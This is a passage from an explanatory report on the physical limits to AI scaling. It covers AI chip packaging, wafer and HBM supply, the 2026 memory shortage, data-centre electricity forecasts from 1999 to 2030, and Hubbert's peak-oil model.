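For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up to include the roughly 10% of production that happens elsewhere. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It put the HBM supply at $31.6 billion, starting from the memory maker Micron's published estimates of the market. Manufacturers use wafers and HBM weeks before they ship the finished chips, so each supply figure covers a period that starts and ends earlier than the calendar year. Epoch AI then repeated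 the calculation thousands of times in a simulation, varying the prices, yields and delays.

The four designers took over 90 percent of the packaging and the HBM, but only about 12 percent of the logic. The packaging figure is better evidence of scarcity than the HBM figure, because Epoch AI calculated it as a share of capacity. It calculated the HBM figure as a share of sales, and AI designers would buy most of the HBM sold even in a glut, since HBM has few other uses. Epoch AI's 2024 study provides better evidence that HBM was scarce, because it found that HBM was nearly sold out until 2026.

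If the four designers had obtained all the advanced logic wafers, they would have had enough for about eight times as many AI chips. The other 88 percent went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* calls logic a softer constraint because AI designers could get more of it by outbidding the makers of those products, without waiting for new factories. In 2023, Apple alone took around 90 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output, so one customer can get most of an advanced process's supply.

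By March 2026, Patel thought this reserve was used up. Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the biggest maker of HBM, and Patel said no more capacity could be shifted from phones and PCs. He said that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) also listed 3 nm wafers and memory among the shortages that month.

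Logic supply tightened this quickly partly because AI chips are moving to a newer process. Nvidia's 2025 chips used the 5 nm family, but Rubin needs 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt. Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would take 1.1 million of these wafers if it were all Rubin. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* puts TSMC's 3 nm output at about 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year, so AI would need 61 percent of it. At the 180,000 a month TSMC is working towards, the share would be 51 percent.

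Patel's claim that nothing more can shift is too strong, even by Patel's own numbers. In the same interview, Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand and predicts that AI will take much of that memory. AI buyers can therefore still get more capacity, but only by pricing out other customers.

### The estimate of 100 million chips

In August 2024, when packaging was the main worry, Epoch AI estimated how many chips a single company could use for one training run by 2030. It counted them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents because it performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100.

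Epoch AI started from current production of 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and assumed growth of 5 to 20 percent a year, which gave a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. About 20 percent of these would become AI chips for data centres. Assuming one company had a 10 to 40 percent share and could use about 80 percent of its computing for training, Epoch AI estimated a median of 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

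Epoch AI matched its median estimate of 100 million H100s to a training run of 9 × 10^29 operations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so that many would need 52 days at full speed. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, they would need a little over four months, which is within the two to nine months Epoch AI allowed. In the same study, Epoch AI expected electric power to run short before chips did.

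Several of the assumptions already look low:

- **Chips shipped in 2024.** The study cited expectations of 1.5 to 2 million H100s. The sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* has Nvidia shipping 2.7 million that year, counting the closely related H200.
- **Wafer output.** Epoch AI's later quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million advanced wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of 53 percent. Rising wafer prices may account for some of this, because the estimates derive from revenue. But even if output stayed at its 2025 level, the total from 2024 to 2030 would be about 25 million, already in the upper half of the range.
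- **AI's share of wafers.** The study's main estimate left out the possibility that AI chips would come to dominate TSMC's best processes, though Epoch AI considered it plausible. In March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis figures that gave Nvidia alone more than 70 percent of 3 nm wafers by 2027.

The study's projection that chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year has held up better. In TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, TSMC forecasts that demand for AI wafers will rise 11-fold over four years, or about 82 percent a year, which is towards the top of that range.

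Companies had bought a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Sales have accelerated since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists Google TPU shipments equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the latest year Epoch AI measured, it will reach about 52 million by the end of the year.

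That is the whole world's supply, and a single training run uses only part of it. A company that owns 25 percent of the world's chips and trains on 80 percent of its own can use a fifth of the total. At that share, a run on 100 million H100-equivalents requires 500 million worldwide. The table shows when the total would be large enough if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

| H100-equivalents in one run | If one company owns 25 percent | If one company owns 10 percent |
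|---|---|---|
| 20 million | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 100 million | May 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 400 million | October 2030 | October 2031 |

The 10 percent column is probably closer to the position of the specialised AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. If growth doesn't slow, a company with either 10 or 25 percent of the chips is on course to reach the median estimate by 2030. If growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year, a company with 25 percent would reach it in late 2030, and one with 10 percent in 2032.

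### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM supply grew almost as fast as packaging. The HBM market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron's figures in Epoch AI's data, although some of that increase reflects higher prices. Unlike the growth in packaging, much of the earlier growth in HBM volume came from production lines that had been making ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and servers.

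Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM reduces total memory output, because a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits, according to figures in Patel's interview. If a manufacturer moves 10 of every 100 DRAM wafers to HBM, it loses 10 wafers' worth of ordinary memory and gains HBM equal to about 3. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so the shortage spread from HBM to memory in general.

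Dwarkesh Patel asked in the interview whether AI chips could use ordinary DRAM. The difficulty is bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. A stack of the HBM in Rubin takes up about 13 millimetres of the chip's edge and transfers around 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge would transfer 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, and the processor would be idle most of the time. AI companies could sell a slower, cheaper service on such chips, but Patel doubts that many customers want one.

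Making more memory of either kind requires new fabs. Patel says the memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Demand from AI models that handle longer texts was foreseeable in 2024, but prices took about a year to reflect it. The companies needed another three to six months to start construction, and a memory fab takes two years to build. The first fabs that matter should open in late 2027 or 2028, more than three years after the first signs of demand. Meanwhile, manufacturers have increased output at existing sites, and Micron bought a Taiwanese factory that had been making older types of chip.

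Clean rooms, not EUV machines, hold memory back in 2026 and 2027, because there is nowhere to put more machines.

Phone buyers are among the first to cut back as memory prices rise. Patel estimates that the price of DRAM has roughly tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, which adds around $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Cheaper phones have thinner margins, so their makers are cutting production instead. In March, Patel forecast that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. AI companies are also spending heavily on memory. Patel agreed in the interview that it accounts for about 30 percent, or $180 billion, of the largest technology companies' $600 billion of capital spending in 2026.

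Small buyers are in an even worse position. The head of Apacer, which assembles memory chips into modules, warns that the supply of DRAM chips to module makers could fall by more than 70 percent in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, according to Chen (2026, *Samsung*). A phone maker that buys from month to month won't have access to the capacity those contracts cover.

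In late November, the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said customers were getting about half of the DRAM they requested. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* also reports that Micron will start moving equipment into its new Hiroshima factory only in the second half of 2028. The figure of one half may overstate the shortage, because buyers who expect to receive less than they order tend to order more than they need.

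The memory makers broadly agree that the shortage will last. Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and continue through 2028. Micron's forecast is much the same (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The chief executive of SK Hynix told investors that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until about 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). All three companies are selling long contracts, and customers who fear years of shortage will accept worse terms.

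Analysts outside the memory industry disagree about how long the shortage will last. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a report for the research firm Gartner, expects no real rebalancing before 2028 and tight DRAM supply through 2030. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow sharply as early as 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who fear that the new fabs will produce more memory than buyers need.

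The construction dates support the longer estimates for 2027, since few new fabs can open before the end of that year. They are much less useful for predicting 2029, when the fabs begun during the shortage will all be producing and the outcome will depend on how much memory AI companies still want to buy.

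## Electricity for data centres, 1999 to 2026

Packaging and memory limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make, and electricity limits how many buyers can run. Forecasters estimated computers' electricity needs long before the AI boom, and the best-known early estimate was several times too high. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first input to run short as AI grew.

### Half of the grid for computing

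In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that "half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument it started.

Huber and Mills assumed that a PC with its peripherals draws about 1,000 watts and that its owner spends 12 hours a week online. They put this at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although their assumptions give only 624. They counted about 1,000 more for making the PC, then added the equipment behind the network, such as routers and the large computers that run websites. Their total for the Internet was 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8 percent of US demand. Including computers that were not online raised the share to 13 percent.

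This was a forecast of demand, but the same numbers give a ceiling on computing. If computers use 13 percent of the country's electricity, and neither the supply nor the electricity needed per unit of computing changes, computing can grow at most 7.7-fold (100 ÷ 13).

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), at the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, checked the conversion factors one by one in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. They started from the estimate of the Internet's electricity use in Mills's longer report, on which the article was based, and reduced it from 295 TWh to 36 TWh.

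| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five websites per server, and 0.3 kilowatts each, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts, not 1,000 |
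| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, and 7 hours a week online, not 12 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 0.3 kilowatts for large ones and 0.05 for small ones, not 1 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kilowatt-hours per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The mainframe figure shows how such errors arise. Mills assumed that a mainframe used 250 kilowatts, half of it for cooling. The laboratory's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts, and a typical new IBM mainframe had a rated maximum of 6.4 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues halved the IBM figure because equipment rarely draws its rated power, multiplied the result by four to include attached devices, and added 50% for cooling. Their estimate was 19.2 kilowatts, less than a tenth of Mills's.

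All the corrections lowered the total, so the errors did not cancel. Part of the dispute was about what to count. Mills argued that 12 hours a week at 1,000 watts was a fair substitute for a PC that draws 200 to 300 watts and stays on for 50 hours a week. The two use about the same electricity, but Koomey and colleagues pointed out that most of those 50 hours have nothing to do with the Internet. They recommended counting all office equipment instead. Koomey (2000) reported in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* that, on this broader count, office, telephone and network equipment together used about 3 percent of US electricity, including the electricity used to make the equipment. Mills had put the comparable share at 13 percent.

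Mills stood by the estimate in testimony to Congress. Mills and Huber also cited Silicon Valley in *Got a Computer?*, where the software company Oracle's campus drew 13 megawatts and the computer maker Sun's six campuses drew about 26. At that rate, the two companies would together use 0.34 TWh a year, about a thousandth of what Mills attributed to the Internet. National statistics were a better test, and they counted against the estimate. US electricity sales grew 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1 percent a year afterwards, just as Internet use took off.

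The forecast that computing would use half of US electricity by 2009 was far too high. Even in 2023, data centres used only about 4.4 percent (Berkeley Lab, 2025). That figure excludes PCs, phones and other devices, but they would have had to use about ten times as much as data centres for the total to reach half.

### Why electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

Correcting the starting figure from 13 percent to 3 percent would have raised the implied ceiling on computing from 7.7-fold to 33-fold. Over a longer period, assuming that the electricity needed per unit of computing stayed constant would have been the bigger mistake. Huber and Mills knew that it was falling but expected demand to grow faster. They cited an industry projection that a leading chip would have 67 times as many transistors in about a decade and draw just under twice the power.

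For most of the 2010s, it didn't. Eric Masanet and co-authors estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6 percent. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (separate virtual computers running on physical servers) rose 6.5-fold. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists the gains that made this possible:

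- **Server efficiency.** The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four.
- **Virtualisation.** The number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five. Virtualisation lets one physical server do many separate jobs that once each had a mostly idle server of their own.
- **Storage.** Drives used almost ten times less energy per terabyte.
- **Cooling and other overheads.** Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, fell by 25 percent.

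The gains from servers, virtualisation and PUE overlap. A faster server can host more workloads, so the virtualisation gain includes part of the server gain. Multiplying all three gives a 27-fold improvement, which would have cut electricity use by about three quarters.

Putting more work on each server did far more to limit electricity use than better cooling. Workloads grew to 6.5 times their 2010 level, but each needed a fifth as many servers, so the number of servers rose by only 30 percent. If each workload had still needed as many servers as in 2010, and energy per server had followed the same path, electricity use would have risen more than fivefold. If PUE alone had not improved, electricity use would have risen about 41 percent.

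Much of this efficiency gain could happen only once. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the largest gain came from moving work out of inefficient company data centres into modern cloud facilities, where AI companies already start. PUE can't fall below 1, and Epoch AI's 2024 study used 1.2 for AI data centres, so eliminating a building's overhead would save only 17 percent. Servers training AI models also have less idle time to fill. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that these servers run at 80 percent of their maximum. They assume only 20 percent in 2030 for servers that answer users' requests, which leaves some unused capacity.

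Chips, however, are still becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. In the 2010s, the work that data centres got from each unit of electricity rose about 25 percent a year, nearly matching the 26 percent annual growth in compute instances. The computing power of AI chips sold now grows 2.5-fold a year, so even with a 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency, the power needed by each year's new chips grows 1.8-fold.

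US data centres used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab. Data Center Dynamics reports that their use grew about 7 percent a year until 2018 and 18 percent a year from then until 2023. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7 percent of US consumption.

Official forecasters repeatedly missed turning points in data centres' electricity use. According to slides published by the Environmental Law Institute, one report raised the possibility that use would double again by 2011, but it stayed nearly flat from 2008 to 2014. A 2016 report then raised the question of whether use would stay flat to 2020. By 2018, use was already above every scenario in that report, which did not anticipate the growth of AI servers.

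Current forecasts also differ widely. Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA), using a broadly similar method in early 2025, expected about 430 TWh. Much of the uncertainty is about the number and type of chips. Since the laboratory's previous report in 2024, the market researchers who supply its data have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but raised their revenue forecasts because each chip is more powerful and more expensive. A forecast that combined the new chip numbers with the old wattage per chip would be wrong.

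### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate of the power needed for a training run on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With supporting equipment and cooling, each chip accounted for 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. On the existing trend, the largest run in 2030 would need 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt, and training to last three times as long:

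*5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208*

*27 megawatts × 208 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts*

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that training would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about seven months. Training the same model in 72 days would require about 17 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's range for a single campus was 1 to 5 gigawatts. It based the lower end on Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the upper end on reports about Stargate, then a planned Microsoft and OpenAI campus. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts of capacity across nearly 300 data centres.

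Epoch AI estimated the power available for AI nationally by subtracting other uses from total US data-centre capacity. It started with about 40 gigawatts of capacity and assumed growth of 15 percent a year, which gives roughly 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses, growing 8 percent a year from 37 gigawatts, would take 60 of those. That left 30 gigawatts for AI, ten times the 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. If the largest company had a third of that capacity and used 80 percent of its share for training, one run could draw about 8 gigawatts. The range for this estimate was 2 to 45 gigawatts.

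The 30 gigawatts is very sensitive to the growth rate because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. Epoch AI considered total growth of 10 to 30 percent a year achievable. With other uses unchanged, 10 percent growth leaves 12 gigawatts for AI, 20 percent leaves 61, and 30 percent leaves 134.

The United States will probably pass 30 gigawatts four years early. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025, a large share of it in the United States. If the country had more than a third of that capacity and adds the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects in 2026, it will pass 30 by the end of the year. Epoch AI had called its growth figures arguably conservative and noted that cloud companies might give AI some of the power meant for other uses.

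Forecasts have risen since. In 2025, Anthropic expected US AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Works in Progress cites a 2025 projection, by Epoch AI and an energy research institute, of 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030. By July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI (Ostrovsky 2026), projected 100 gigawatts for the United States alone if the trend continues.

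The estimates for campuses and training runs have held up better. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and Meta plans to open a 1.7-gigawatt first phase of a new site by early 2028. The estimate of 1 to 5 gigawatts for a campus by 2030 still looks reasonable. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, revisited the largest training runs. Epoch AI summarises the paper's forecast as 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, a range that includes the original estimate of 6.

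### Getting round slow grid connections

Much of the US grid's generating capacity is idle most of the time. Epoch AI's 2024 study gives about 1,200 gigawatts of installed capacity and an average output of 477 gigawatts in 2023. But a utility has to serve every customer on the hottest afternoon of the year, so it can't promise a new data centre round-the-clock power just because plants are idle at night. The utility may also need new lines, substations and transformers. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the wait for large transformers at two to four years.

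Developers therefore build their own power plants. xAI used gas turbines on site to open Colossus quickly, initially as a 140-megawatt data centre. Ostrovsky cites Colossus as proof that a company in a hurry does not have to wait for the grid. Other developers use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

On-site power is harder to scale than the xAI example suggests. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, a data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, because its load varies and it can't tolerate failures. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States. If this is generator capacity, it could support 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand.

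Turbine makers can't keep up with demand either. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, and Knowledge Problem reports that delivery times are approaching seven years. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily a faster way to power data centres at scale. It checked satellite images of the US projects and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building.

Batteries can smooth out swings in an AI data centre's load, which can repeatedly change by more than half the site's rated capacity within a second. They can also carry a site through a short peak in demand on the grid, though most run down after a few hours. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

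Flexible demand could free far more power. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing US grid could serve another 76 gigawatts if new data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down when the grid is busiest. This cut is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers have nevertheless become more willing to try.

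A company can also divide one training run among sites on different grids. Google probably did this for its Gemini Ultra model, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. The sites must exchange data constantly, but the study concluded that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second, in line with the trend for existing data centres, would support larger runs than the power supply would. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres could share a 10-gigawatt run. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, which suggests that single sites have not yet reached their limit.

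### Costs and local objections

In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure for powering the chips in a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. Delay is expensive too. If a gigawatt of data centre, at Patel's figure of $50 billion, lost all its value over the five years that Smith and colleagues assume for AI chips, each month without power would waste roughly $800 million. The building lasts longer than the chips, so the true loss is lower, but still easily large enough to justify paying extra for early power.

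Some of the harm falls on people who live near the sites. In Memphis, the turbines at Colossus reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers working for *TIME* found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. Gas has also made data centres' power slightly dirtier than the grid's. Ostrovsky estimates that 65 percent of their power is nonrenewable, compared with 57 percent for the country as a whole.

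The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76 percent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose about as much as the national average despite heavy demand from data centres. Between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the rest of the country.

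Opposition to data centres has become a risk for developers. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data centres, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, face new risk after the November midterm elections. This overstates what AI companies could lose. Smith and colleagues project that all US data centres will need only about 104 gigawatts of additional grid connections between 2024 and 2030, so developers were already unlikely to build all 191 gigawatts this decade.

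Such inflated plans are also a problem for utilities, because someone has to pay for the power plants even if the demand doesn't appear. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that US utilities have raised their five-year spending plans by 20 percent in a year, and questions whether the demand forecasts behind those plans are reliable.

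### Whether power limits AI now

Power does not currently limit total AI computing in the United States. If it did, unused chips would pile up and the shortage of memory and packaging would ease. Individual companies may still have chips waiting for a building or a power connection.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky says the US will "probably" keep up with demand, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. The National Center for Energy Analytics also thinks the country is technically able to build enough gas supply and power plants, but sees institutions and regulation as the main obstacles.

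Some warnings of a national electricity shortage mislead by comparing growth rates that apply to very different totals. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data-centre power demand is growing 19 percent a year and the grid only 2 percent. But data centres used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, so 19 percent growth adds about 36 TWh a year, while 2 percent growth in the national total adds about 82 TWh. The difficulty is that other uses are growing too. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres will account for only a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

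Grid operators have to plan for peak demand in their own regions, and spare power in another part of the country may not reach them. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest US grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. MISO, which runs another large grid between Louisiana and Minnesota, has warned that its risk of shortages could grow without new plants.

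The think tank CSIS goes further in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which treats electricity as the bottleneck for American AI. Industry leaders have made similar statements. Asked what would do most to speed up the supply of compute, Sam Altman answered "Electrons." His answer fits the experience of a company that has money and chip orders and is looking for somewhere to build.

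Power is often the binding constraint at particular sites. Ostrovsky says grid connections have delayed AI companies, and an expert quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* describes the limit as getting a lot of power "on time, at the right node", meaning the right point on the grid. In Northern Virginia, for example, many large data centres draw on the same local network. Developers there can't use surplus power in another state, though they can build in that state instead.

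Whether electricity limits AI compute nationally could change before 2030. Growing from about 30 gigawatts of US AI capacity at the end of 2026 to 100 in 2030 would take another 70 gigawatts. On-site gas might supply 9 to 21 gigawatts, but a turbine ordered in 2026 with a seven-year wait would arrive in 2033. The 76 gigawatts from flexible demand would be enough in principle, but the technical solutions are still early proposals. The IEA says that bottlenecks have already made the fastest growth scenarios for the next few years less likely, while investment in new equipment could allow faster growth after 2030.

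## Peak oil and natural gas

Many of the power plants that developers are building beside US data centres burn natural gas. In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that US gas production would peak around 1970 and then decline. He made a similar forecast for US oil, and it became famous when oil output began to fall in the early 1970s. For each fuel, Hubbert estimated the total amount that wells would ever produce, then used that total to derive a ceiling on yearly output and the date when output would reach it.

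### A curve with a fixed area

US crude oil output doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930, according to Hubbert's *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). By the end of 1955, US wells had produced about 53 billion barrels, half of them in the previous 16 years. A finite resource can't support that kind of growth for long, so Hubbert asked what shape the rest of the production curve could take.

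A graph of yearly oil production against time starts at zero, before the first well, and returns to zero when the oil is gone. The area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced. For a given total, a higher peak leaves less oil for the years after it. Hubbert drew the curve, apparently by hand, on a grid where each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels. A total of 150 billion barrels allowed six rectangles under the curve, and past production had already filled two.

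Hubbert's figure of 150 billion barrels came largely from other geologists. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. He then tried 200 billion, in case the first total had missed as much oil as eight fields the size of East Texas, one of the country's giant fields. His projected output peaked around 1965 with the lower total and around 1970 with the higher one. *Development of Hubbert's Peak Oil Theory and Analysis of its Continued Validity* (Peebles, 2017) puts the two peaks at roughly 2.7 and 3 billion barrels a year.

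In 1959, Hubbert gave the curve a formula. Let R be the total that wells will ever produce, Q the amount produced by year t, and T the year of the peak. Then Q follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches R:

*Q = R ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))*

The constant b sets how fast output grows in the early years. Yearly production P is the slope of this curve:

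*P = 2Pmax ÷ (1 + cosh(b(t − T))), where Pmax = bR ÷ 4*

The function cosh x, the average of e^x and e^−x, equals 1 at the peak and grows equally on both sides. So the bell is symmetrical, and output peaks when half of the oil is gone.

### Why a third more oil hardly moved the peak

Two of Hubbert's figures are enough to fit the formula for any total. Wells had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, and output in 1955 was 2.42 billion. On a logistic curve, P = bQ(1 − Q/R), which gives b. The time from the start of 1956 to the peak is then

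*(1/b) × ln(R/Q − 1)*

For a total of 150 billion barrels, b is 0.071 and the time to the peak is 8.7 years, so output peaks in late 1964 at 2.7 billion barrels a year, almost exactly as Hubbert drew it. For 200 billion, b is 0.0625 and the time to the peak is 16.5 years, so output peaks in mid-1972 at 3.1 billion barrels a year. Under the formula, the larger total delays the peak by nearly eight years, compared with about five in Hubbert's hand-drawn curves.

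The shift is small in both versions because much of the extra oil comes out after the peak. A symmetrical curve puts 25 of the extra 50 billion barrels before the peak, enough for about eight years at around 3 billion barrels a year. Hubbert's drawing put only about 15 billion before the peak, enough for five years. Even doubling the total from 150 to 300 billion barrels would delay the peak only to 1983. The peak date depends on the logarithm of the total, just as the date when demand meets a ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling's height, so a poor estimate of the oil in the ground can still give nearly the right date.

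### The US record from 1970 to 2008

US output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, or 3.5 billion over the year. Hubbert had predicted the right year using his larger estimate of total US oil, but the actual peak was nearly 20 percent higher than he had forecast, as Vaclav Smil points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. Hubbert's main estimate, 150 billion barrels, put the peak five years too early. In 1962, he again gave two dates, 1966 or 1967 if the total was 175 billion barrels and the early 1970s if it was 225 billion. His reputation for timing therefore rests on the larger estimate in each pair.

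Hubbert's forecast was still remarkable, because the official one was much worse. The US Geological Survey, where Vincent McKelvey was Hubbert's main opponent, estimated that the country had up to 590 billion barrels of crude oil, enough to meet projected demand beyond the end of the century, according to the 2014 conference abstract *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*. The standard method of the 1950s assumed that undrilled basins would yield as much oil per unit volume of sediment as similar drilled ones. Companies had presumably drilled the most promising basins first, so this method probably overestimated the rest. The Survey had been too pessimistic in 1919, when it estimated US reserves at 6.74 billion barrels and its chief geologist expected them to last 17 or 18 years. The country now produces that many barrels in about 16 months.

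The table uses the same logistic formula, fitted to 1955, for the Survey's 590 billion barrels and Hubbert's 200 billion. The Survey did not draw such a curve itself. The table's figures are in millions of barrels a day.

| Year | Actual US output | Curve for 200 billion barrels | Curve for 590 billion barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 2004 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 19.9 |
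| 2018 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 17.2 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 14.6 |

For nearly four decades after the peak, Hubbert's total gave the better forecast. In 2008, his curve was 40 percent too low, while the Survey's total implied four times the actual output. The Survey's larger total comes close to actual output in 2025, but only by luck, because its curve has been falling since 2002 while actual output is rising.

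Even before 2008, US oil output fell more slowly than Hubbert forecast. Smil puts output in 2000 at 2.3 times the forecast. This gap is larger than the one the table shows for 2004 because its size depends on which of Hubbert's curves one uses. Part of the gap came from Alaska, which Hubbert had not counted. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) reports that Alaskan fields lifted US output to a second peak of 9.14 million barrels a day in 1986. Without Alaska, output fell much as he had predicted.

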